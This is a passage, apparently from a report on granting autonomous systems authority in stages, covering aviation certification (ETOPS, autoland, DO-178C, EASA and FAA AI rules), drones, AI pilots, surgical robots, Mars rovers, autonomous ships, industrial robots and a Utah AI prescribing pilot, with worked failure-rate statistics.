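| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines on a 12-hour flight |
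|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 8 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 35 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 76 million |

The last column comes from a simple calculation. If r is the shutdown rate per engine-hour, T the length of the flight and D the length of the diversion, both in hours, the chance that one engine stops is about 2Tr and the chance that the other then stops during the diversion is Dr. The chance of both is

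2Tr × Dr = 2TDr²

This estimate overstates the risk because it treats every shutdown as if it happened at the farthest point from an airport. The estimated risk is proportional to the square of the shutdown rate r, so halving r allows a diversion four times as long at the same risk. The permitted rates fall fast enough that the risk decreases at each stage, even though the aircraft flies farther from an airport.

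The formula also explains why regulators could collect enough evidence. A one-in-76-million event is too rare to measure by waiting for it, but single shutdowns are much more common. At the 120-minute limit, a fleet would have 12 or 13 shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours. Defense Daily calculated that even at the lower rate of 0.01, a shutdown would occur about once in 6,200 eight-hour flights.

Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018) describes the usual stages for an airline, which starts at 75 or 90 minutes, moves to 120 after about a year of experience, and reaches 180 after about another year. Boeing pressed the FAA to skip these stages for the 777 and approve it for 180 minutes on the day of delivery. The FAA agreed, based on extensive tests before the aircraft entered service, but European regulators held their airlines to 120 minutes for a year, according to Air & Space's *Old Faithful*. American rules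 now allow either route. Approvals have since gone beyond 180 minutes, and in 2014 EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, approved the Airbus A350 for up to 370.

Airlines must keep monitoring the shutdown rate after approval. If it rises above a set level, the airline has to look for a common cause and report to the FAA, but it does not automatically lose its approval. This leeway is sensible for small fleets, because a single shutdown can raise their rate sharply. An airline with two twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulates only 16,000 engine-hours, so one shutdown would give it a rate of about 0.06 per 1,000 engine-hours, three times the fleet limit for 180-minute approval.

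Regulators sometimes shorten the permitted diversion time. In April 2018 the FAA cut it from 330 minutes to 140 for Boeing 787s with one version of a Rolls-Royce engine, after inspectors found cracked compressor blades. If one engine stopped, the other would have to run at high thrust for hours, which could make its own blades fail. The formula above assumes that engine failures are independent, which would not be true in this case.

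Since 1985, no twin-engine airliner appears to have crashed on an extended flight because its engines failed independently. Failures of both engines from a shared cause have come closer to killing people. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 leaked fuel over the Atlantic because mechanics had fitted mismatched parts, and both engines stopped. The pilots glided to the Azores, and all 306 people on board survived. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) lists fuel exhaustion, cargo fires and loss of cabin pressure, as well as engine reliability, as safety reasons for its rule.

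### Automatic landing in fog

A British European Airways Trident made the first automatic landing with paying passengers in June 1965. The Trident did not gain approval for landings in really thick fog until the 1970s. Regulators widened this authority by category. Each category has a decision height, at which the pilots must see enough of the runway or climb away, and a minimum distance that they must be able to see along it:

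| Category | Decision height | Minimum visibility along the runway |
|---|---|---|
| I | At least 200 feet | 550 metres |
| II | 100 to 200 feet | 300 metres |
| IIIA | Below 100 feet, or none | 175 metres |
| IIIB | Below 50 feet, or none | 50 metres |
| IIIC | None | None |

These are the traditional subdivisions of Category III. Airlines do not use IIIC, because the crew still has to see well enough to taxi after landing.

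Manufacturers have to show that an aircraft will touch down too early, too late or too far to one side in no more than about one landing in a million. When a condition such as the wind is at its worst permitted value, the limit is one in 100,000. To show one in a million with test flights alone, a manufacturer would need about three million landings without a miss, by the rule of three. Manufacturers instead simulate landings with random winds, weights and errors in the guidance signal, and make enough real landings to check the simulator.

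Each airline then demonstrates that it can use the system. European guidance has asked for at least 30 landings, or 100 if the airline wants a decision height below 50 feet. Even 100 successful landings show only that the failure rate is below 3%, with 95% confidence, so the landings mainly check the airline's crews, procedures and maintenance.

The airline can make these landings in clear weather, when the pilots would see an error and take over. Successful landings in clear weather also count as evidence for fog because the system relies mainly on radio beams, which pass through fog. A system that found the runway with a camera would need separate evidence for fog, as the ramp robot needs separate evidence for night work.

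An automatic landing system can lose authority within seconds. On many Boeing airliners, the display shows LAND 3 when the system could lose any one part and still complete the landing. It shows LAND 2 when another failure would leave the landing to the pilots, though without a sudden swerve or dive. If one part fails at 1,000 feet during an approach in 100-metre visibility, the display changes to LAND 2, which is not enough for such thick fog, so the crew climbs away. If the part fails in the last 100 feet or so, the remaining equipment finishes the landing, because a second failure in those few seconds is extremely unlikely. A fault in the airport's radio beams or runway lights can also rule out the approach categories for lower visibility.

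### Failure rates and lines of code

Certification sets acceptable failure rates according to the harm a failure could cause. For large airliners, the usual scale is:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | B |
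| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |

The level depends on the aircraft as well as the failure. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the European body that writes aviation equipment standards, notes that a catastrophic failure means level A for a large passenger aircraft but may mean only level C for many small private ones.

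Engineers can estimate how often a pump will break, but they cannot show by testing that software fails less than once in a billion hours. The software levels therefore set how rigorously developers must work. The main standard, DO-178C, has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. At the higher levels, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace all code back to a requirement.

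Suppose the requirement is to sound a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. A programmer can write this as one line with two conditions, and a reviewer can compare the line with the requirement. At level A, tests must also show that each condition changes the result by itself. Three tests are enough: low with the wheels up, low with the wheels down, and high with the wheels up. Only the first should trigger the warning. If no test runs a piece of code, a test or requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

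A neural network trained on thousands of landings might give the same warnings, but no line in it would correspond to height or wheels. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Coverage therefore cannot show what the tests missed. The training data partly replaces the requirements, and gaps in it are hard to see. If it contained no landings at high-altitude airports, a reviewer could not discover that by reading the network's millions of numbers.

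### European and American schemes for AI

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. EASA (2026) gives four levels:

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Supports a person who gathers information or decides |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time |

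The severity of a failure is separate from the system's level of autonomy. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying that it will initially accept machine learning only in systems without level A or B components, and only if the training is supervised and finished before use. A Level 1 adviser could therefore be unacceptable if bad advice were dangerous enough. Keeping severity separate avoids the mistake, which the SAE driving levels invite, of treating low autonomy as evidence of low risk.

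EASA's central idea is learning assurance, which extends the usual checks on development to the training process. Developers must document where the data came from and whether it represents the intended operational domain. They then test the model on independent data and estimate how well its performance will hold for new inputs. If they change the hardware or software that runs the model, they must determine which checks to repeat.

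EASA has begun turning these ideas into regulation. In November 2025 it proposed general standards for Levels 1 and 2, with public comment open until March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance that covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA expects the human user to be remote or absent in some Level 3 operations.

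The FAA started from individual projects instead of a general framework. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. The first approvals will go to learned systems. A learning system, like a robot that learns on site, may change so that its past record no longer describes it.

In one early project, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The company chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence to use without much risk. It described the network, its training data and its operational domain, and supplied test results. The FAA agreed on a method for showing compliance and did not relax its requirements, even though the network was only one part of a larger system. The project is a useful precedent for documenting compliance,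 but it offers little guidance for a network that steers, because a pilot can ignore a bad recommendation.

The two agencies are also contributing to a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

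The FAA worries that the draft focuses on how developers build a system instead of on the finished product. It wants applicants to set and meet requirements for six characteristics of the trained model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and the completeness of its data. The concern is reasonable, since a developer can follow every step and still produce a poor model. But the completeness of the data is as hard to judge as coverage is in a carmaker's safety case.

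### Drones and the Specific Operations Risk Assessment

An international group of aviation authorities designed the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which European regulators use for medium-risk drone flights. It scores the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, then combines the two scores into a level from I to VI. The level determines how reliable the operation must be and how strong the evidence must be.

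Take a delivery drone 2 metres across that flies at up to 30 metres per second. Under version 2.5 of SORA, the classification works as follows:

1. Its route crosses countryside with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre. For a drone of this size and speed, that gives a ground risk class of 4.
2. The operator fits a parachute and shows that it makes an impact much less dangerous. This lowers the class to 3.
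3. The drone stays below 150 metres in uncontrolled airspace over the countryside, where it will meet few other aircraft. That puts it in air risk class b, the second lowest of four.
4. Ground class 3 and air class b together give level II.

If the same drone flies over a town with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, its ground class is 6, or 5 with the parachute. More aircraft fly low over towns, so the air class rises to c, and the result is level IV.

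Level II corresponds to losing control of the drone no more than once in 100 flight hours, and level IV to once in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence from flight hours alone, an operator would need about 300 hours without a loss of control for level II and 30,000 for level IV. The operator can declare that it meets many level II requirements, but for level IV in the European Union, EASA examines the drone's design. The extra evidence is proportionate to the danger, because about a hundred times as many people live under a level IV route. However, the population figure is an average and will be far too low if the drone crosses a field during a music festival.

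### The American rule for flights out of sight

The United States has widened authority for drones in steps since 2014. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) traces these steps from individual exemptions, through a general rule for small drones in 2016, to a 2021 rule on flights at night and over people. Flying beyond the operator's line of sight generally still needs individual permission. In November 2026, for example, the FAA authorised Skyways to fly a drone from a Shell site in Louisiana to an offshore platform (Comoglio, *FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform*, 2026).

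A proposed rule called Part 108 would replace these case-by-case decisions for routine flights. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes it as a way for qualified operators to fly at larger scale without individual waivers. According to SkyTrade, a company in the drone business, the rule has two tiers, and the lower one is quicker to obtain but more limited. Under the 2025 proposal, a parcel company with only a lower-tier permit could operate at most 100 drones, each weighing no more than 55 pounds. A larger operation would need a certificate and a safety management system.

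The FAA missed its congressional deadline of 7 December 2026 to issue the final Part 108 rule. The rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 8 December, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

The main dispute is over who gives way. Many small aircraft do not broadcast their position, so a drone that relies on such broadcasts cannot detect them. The proposal would require these aircraft to yield to drones in some circumstances, which would place less demand on the drone's environment model and more on other pilots. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, lists exceptions to this requirement near airports, in busier controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether it broadcasts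 or not. The association has the better safety argument, because a pilot may find it very hard to see a small drone in time to give way.

### Automatic recovery and AI pilots

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16 fighters. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. This is a form of runtime assurance in which a person is the main controller. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding the collision third. The system therefore acts only after an alert pilot would have pulled up.

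By the early 2020s, the manufacturer Lockheed Martin credited its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. The individual cases are strong evidence because recordings show how close each aircraft came to the ground. But calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent and the number of times it intervened unnecessarily.

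The X-62A is an F-16 that the Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI pilots trained by reinforcement learning controlled it during 21 test flights in a programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. The AI then flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to attacks. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but DARPA reported that they did not need to during the dogfights.

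The flights show that a learned controller can handle a real fighter in a demanding task under supervision, but they are weak evidence for removing the safety pilots. Even if none of the 21 flights had needed an intervention, the 95% upper limit on the intervention rate would be about 13% per flight. The software also kept changing, so no single version made all 21 flights. DARPA did not publish who won the dogfights.

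### Shared data, stable designs and countable failures

Staging worked for airliners partly because airlines learn from each other's failures. An engine shutdown in one fleet counts towards the shutdown rate for every airline with the same aircraft and engine. Official investigators publish their findings on serious accidents, and since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of smaller incidents in the United States. Crew members who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, so they have less reason to hide mistakes than staff who would lose a useful robot by reporting a near miss.

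The designs also change slowly. An engine type may stay in service for decades, and engineers assess modifications before airlines install them, so last year's record is relevant to this year's flights. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a change gets too little attention. During development, Boeing increased how far an automatic function called MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. This in effect gave the software about four times as much authority without a matching review of the evidence, and a safety assessment submitted to the FAA still gave the smaller figure. MCAS also relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings caused it to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died in the crashes.

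Shared data did not prevent the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. After the first, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

Software that stays fixed after training can meet the condition of a stable design, and companies can share data about it, but its failures are harder to count than an engine's. An engine shutdown is unmistakable, and every airline records it in much the same way. When a neural network recommends a poor cruising altitude, nothing stops working, and the flight may only burn more fuel. To calculate a failure rate, someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a poor recommendation, then check both the recommendations pilots followed and those they rejected.

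## Staged authority in surgery, space, shipping and workplaces

A pilot who gets a poor altitude recommendation from an AI system can ignore it. In other fields, the person who could step in may be standing next to the machine or may be on another planet. This affects how much authority people give a machine, and so does what happens if the machine simply stops:

| Field | Who can intervene, and how soon | Result of a sudden stop |
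|---|---|---|
| Surgery | A surgeon in the room, within seconds | A patient with an unfinished operation |
| Mars rovers | Engineers on Earth, usually the next day | A parked rover |
| Shipping | A crew on board, or an operator ashore if the link holds | A drifting ship |
| Factories | A safety circuit, in a fraction of a second | A motionless arm, or a fallen humanoid |

### Surgical robots

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, reviewed the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023:

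| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 (86%) |
| 2 | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a particular task | 4 (8%) |
| 3 | Also plans the procedure for the individual patient, under supervision | 3 (6%) |
| 4 | Performs a complete procedure with minimal intervention | None |
| 5 | Operates without a surgeon | None |

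The Level 3 robots mill bone for knee and hip implants, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. But *Surgery 4.0* rates robotic bone milling as Level 4, so a level means little unless the scale is specified.

A robot can be cleared at a higher level without first proving itself at the lower ones. The FDA cleared 44 of the 49 because they were substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, which manufacturers show mainly through non-clinical tests. Only 19 had clinical data, though these included all three robots at Level 3. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which a series of small changes adds up to a very different device. The same thing would happen if the campus manager let the ramp robot use a slightly steeper ramp each month because it had managed the last one.

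The surgeon grants the robot authority separately in each operation. With the bone-milling robot TSolution One, the surgeon chooses a plan for the patient's bone, then watches the robot cut it. If the robot fails, the surgeon can finish by hand. Honl and colleagues reported in 2003 on a trial of an earlier version, Robodoc, in which system failures forced surgeons to complete 13 of 74 hip operations manually. Of the 61 hips the robot finished, 11 later dislocated, compared with 3 of 80 in the manual group. A surgeon can take over when the robot visibly stops, but these dislocations happened after the operation, when it was too late to take over.

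In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University had a robot operate on gallbladders from dead pigs without a surgeon's help. Their system, SRT-H, uses two neural networks. One converts camera images into instructions in ordinary language, including corrections when something goes wrong, and the other converts the instructions into movements. The robot completed all 17 tasks needed to clip and cut the duct and artery on each of eight gallbladders that were not used in its training.

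A robot that succeeds in all eight of its test procedures could still have a failure rate as high as 31%, the 95% upper confidence limit. Counting each of the 136 tasks as a separate trial lowers the limit to 2.2% per task, but a robot with that failure rate would still fail in 31% of 17-task procedures. Surgeons seriously injure a bile duct in roughly three of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals, so a tester would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury to show that a robot does no worse.

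The experiment also left out much of the danger of surgery. Dead tissue does not bleed or move with breathing. The robot performed only one phase of the removal, while a surgeon must also expose the duct and artery and separate the gallbladder from the liver. Trials on living animals would be a sensible next stage, because they add bleeding and breathing without putting a patient at risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review of AI in chest surgery, found no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients.

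### Mars rovers

A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, so nobody on Earth can watch a rover drive and stop it in time. The team that runs NASA's Perseverance rover can usually send commands at most once per Martian day, or sol. If the rover has to wait for instructions about a rock, it loses the rest of the day. Letting a robot decide for itself therefore saves far more time on Mars than on a campus, where an attendant could answer in seconds.

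Verma, Hartman and colleagues (2022), in *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations*, describe how the team gave the rover more freedom after it landed in February 2021. For each new driving function, the team first arranged a trial in which an error would do no harm, then one close to normal use with extra safety checks:

| Function | Harmless trial | Realistic trial |
|---|---|---|
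| Visual odometry, which measures movement from images | The rover calculated its position but ignored the result | It used the result to steer |
| Guarded driving, which stops before obstacles | It treated small, safe rocks as obstacles | It drove towards a real hazard |
| AutoNav, which chooses the path | It crossed ground without obstacles | It found a way around a large rock |

In the last trial, the team tightened the limits on the suspension so that the rover would stop at once if a front wheel began to climb the rock. Two successful AutoNav trials give almost no information about the failure rate, since the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate would be 78%. Their purpose was to confirm on Mars the results of much more extensive tests on Earth.

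The team released visual odometry for general use on sol 100 and AutoNav around sol 129. Until then, the team had limited drives to about 30 metres, the distance over which planners could reliably locate obstacles. With AutoNav, the rover covered nearly 500 metres in 5 sols instead of the 17 it would otherwise have needed.

In a 31-sol campaign in 2022, Perseverance drove 5 kilometres and planned 94.8% of that distance itself. Earlier rovers used such autonomy for less than 7% of their driving, according to Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023) in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*. Perseverance's overall share is less clear. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that it did over 90% of its driving autonomously, but in their breakdown of 42 kilometres driven up to December 2025, the rover chose its own path for only 75%. The higher figure probably includes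 drives in which the rover analysed the ground but followed a path sent from Earth, so the 75% is a better measure of how much authority it used.

The team also expanded the terrain on which the rover could use AutoNav. At first the rover could not use it on slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a cautious limit based on tests in sand. In spring 2024, steep and rocky ground prevented any AutoNav driving for two months. Engineers raised the limit after running simulations with many random variations, and the rover later climbed slopes steeper than 20 degrees autonomously. When new driving software arrived in August 2025, the team kept some features switched off because engineers had removed motors from the test rover on Earth and could not finish checking those features.

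AutoNav models only the shape of the ground, so it may treat a flat patch of deep sand as safe. People on Earth make up for this known gap in its environment model by marking areas that the rover must avoid.

When a check fails, the rover normally stops and waits for instructions. This happened repeatedly in late 2024 on 75 metres of ground so featureless that visual odometry had nothing to track. Visual odometry has succeeded 99.83% of the time over the whole mission, but 34 of its failures, or 42% of the total, occurred on that stretch. At the usual rate of about one measurement per metre, it failed there nearly half the time. The planners eventually switched off the usual check and required one successful measurement every 20 metres, because the rover could still free itself after spinning its wheels for that distance. This physical reason for the new limit makes the exception easier to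 defend than simply ignoring a nuisance alarm.

In December 2025 the Perseverance team also let generative AI plan routes, which people had always done before (NASA JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). Engineers still checked the commands in simulation before sending them.

### Autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has distinguished four degrees of ship autonomy:

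1. Automated systems support the crew, who remain on board and in control.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, with a crew on board who can take over.
3. People elsewhere control the ship, with no crew on board.
4. The ship's own system makes decisions and acts on them.

A ship may use several degrees of autonomy on one voyage, for example by sailing itself in open water and handing control to an operator ashore as it nears port. Like the SAE driving levels, the degrees do not measure competence. A ship at the third degree may have very simple software but needs an excellent communication link.

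In May 2026 the IMO adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, such ships must be as safe as conventional ones. The code sets goals instead of prescribing one examination for every ship. The master keeps overall responsibility even when ashore, as PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) reports.

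The IMO is introducing its rules for autonomous ships in stages. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) describes plans for an "experience-building phase", followed by a mandatory code that the IMO expects to adopt by July 2030 and bring into force in January 2032. The IMO expects to continue work on the mandatory version in 2028, although The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) suggests that the code could become mandatory as early as that year.

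Authority can grow slowly in practice, as it did on the Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland*. In 2017 its owner, the fertiliser company Yara, planned to run it with a crew from 2018, by remote control in 2019 and autonomously from 2020. The 80-metre, 120-container ship entered commercial service in 2022 with a crew on board, for a trial that Yara expected to last two years. Its coastal route was short, so it could sail through the same channels and currents repeatedly. In China, the container ship *Zhi Fei* has since completed what The Maritime Executive calls the first fully autonomous end-to-end container voyage.

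Suppose a ship makes 200 voyages a year, and in two years its crew never has to prevent an accident. The 95% upper confidence limit on the accident rate would be 0.75% of voyages, or 1.5 accidents a year once the crew leaves. The navigation record, even if perfect, also covers only the jobs the software did during the trial, so it is no evidence that the ship can operate without a crew to fight fires, repair engines and rescue people from the water.

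If an autonomous ship leaves its operational domain or loses its link, it needs a safe fallback, such as anchoring or holding its position. But stopping can make matters worse, as it can for a shuttle on a railway crossing. In a narrow channel, the ship could drift aground or block other traffic, and a repair crew may need hours to reach it. Designers therefore have to plan a fallback for each part of the route before removing any of the crew.

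### Industrial robots and humanoids

The owners of most factory robots make sure that a wrong movement cannot seriously hurt anyone, and do not have to show that the robot understands its surroundings. The main international standard, ISO 10218, received a major revision in 2025. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists two robot classes with different safety requirements, a maximum-force test for one of them, and new cybersecurity rules. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) says the revision also includes requirements for work close to people.

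The usual arrangements for robots allow progressively more contact with people. A robot may work behind a fence and stop when someone opens the gate. It may work in the open and stop when someone comes too near. Or it may touch people if its force stays low enough. The evidence for each arrangement is mostly measurements of stopping times, distances and forces.

Suppose a robot arm and a person are moving towards each other, the arm at 1 metre per second and the person at 1.6 metres per second. The arm's sensors take 0.1 seconds to react to the person, and the arm then takes 0.4 seconds to stop. In that half-second the person covers 0.8 metres, while the arm moves 0.1 metres before it starts braking and 0.2 metres as it brakes. With a margin of 0.2 metres for sensor error, the arm has to start reacting when the person is 1.3 metres away. This distance is the same however well the robot does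 its job, as long as its sensors and brakes work.

Where contact is allowed, engineers can limit speed instead. Treating the body as a spring gives a maximum speed of

v = F / √(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂

where F is the highest acceptable force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m₁ and m₂ are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. For a brief blow to the chest, the ISO guidance on contact with people uses a force of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. A robot with an effective mass of 15 kilograms could then move at up to about 0.54 metres per second.

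The limit is based on contact with a blunt surface. If the same robot holds a knife, a much smaller force can cause a serious wound, so engineers have to assess the tool and the task along with the arm. Force limits also don't protect people from a heavy part the robot drops. ISO (2025) notes that the standard does not fully address places open to the public, where children may behave in ways that trained workers do not.

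Cutting the power to a fixed arm usually makes it safe, but a two-legged humanoid that loses power falls over. A 65-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor releases about 570 joules in a fall, while the chest limit above corresponds to about 1.6 joules. Only part of the energy would reach a person, but the gap is so large that a force limit on the arms cannot make the whole robot safe. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively. Until such a standard is in use, keeping people out of the robot's reach remains more convincing protection than limiting its force.

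Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit has worked in an area separated from people at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, where it had moved more than 100,000 containers by November 2025. This is good evidence that Digit can do useful work for long periods, but not of how it behaves when someone walks in front of it, because the separation prevented that. A company that wants to remove the barrier needs new tests with dummies and a record of every fall the robot had while it was separated from people.

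### AI prescriptions in Utah

A Utah pilot lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments, with less physician oversight as the number of patients grows (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and checks only a weekly sample after that.

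These counts can reveal common errors. If the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 20, the chance of seeing at least one in the first 100 patients is 99%. If it makes one with only one patient in 1,000, the chance is 10% in the first 100 and 39% in the first 500. Even after 500 patients without a serious error, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at six in 1,000, with 95% confidence. These figures also depend on the physician noticing every error. If a patient forgets to mention a pregnancy, and the physician sees only the same answers as the AI, both may miss it.

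The weekly sample is unlikely to fill the gap. Suppose the system treats 200 patients a week and a physician checks 20 of them. If the system makes one serious error per 1,000 patients, an error occurs about every five weeks, but the physician reviews one only about every 50 weeks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the pilot's length at 12 months unless the parties extend it, so the pilot could easily end before a serious error appeared in the sample.

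The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm it can do, much as a force limit does for a robot arm. That restriction is a better reason to accept the pilot than the patient counts are. If Nolla Health wanted to add stronger drugs, its record with skin creams would be little evidence about those drugs' rare side effects, so the patient count should start again.
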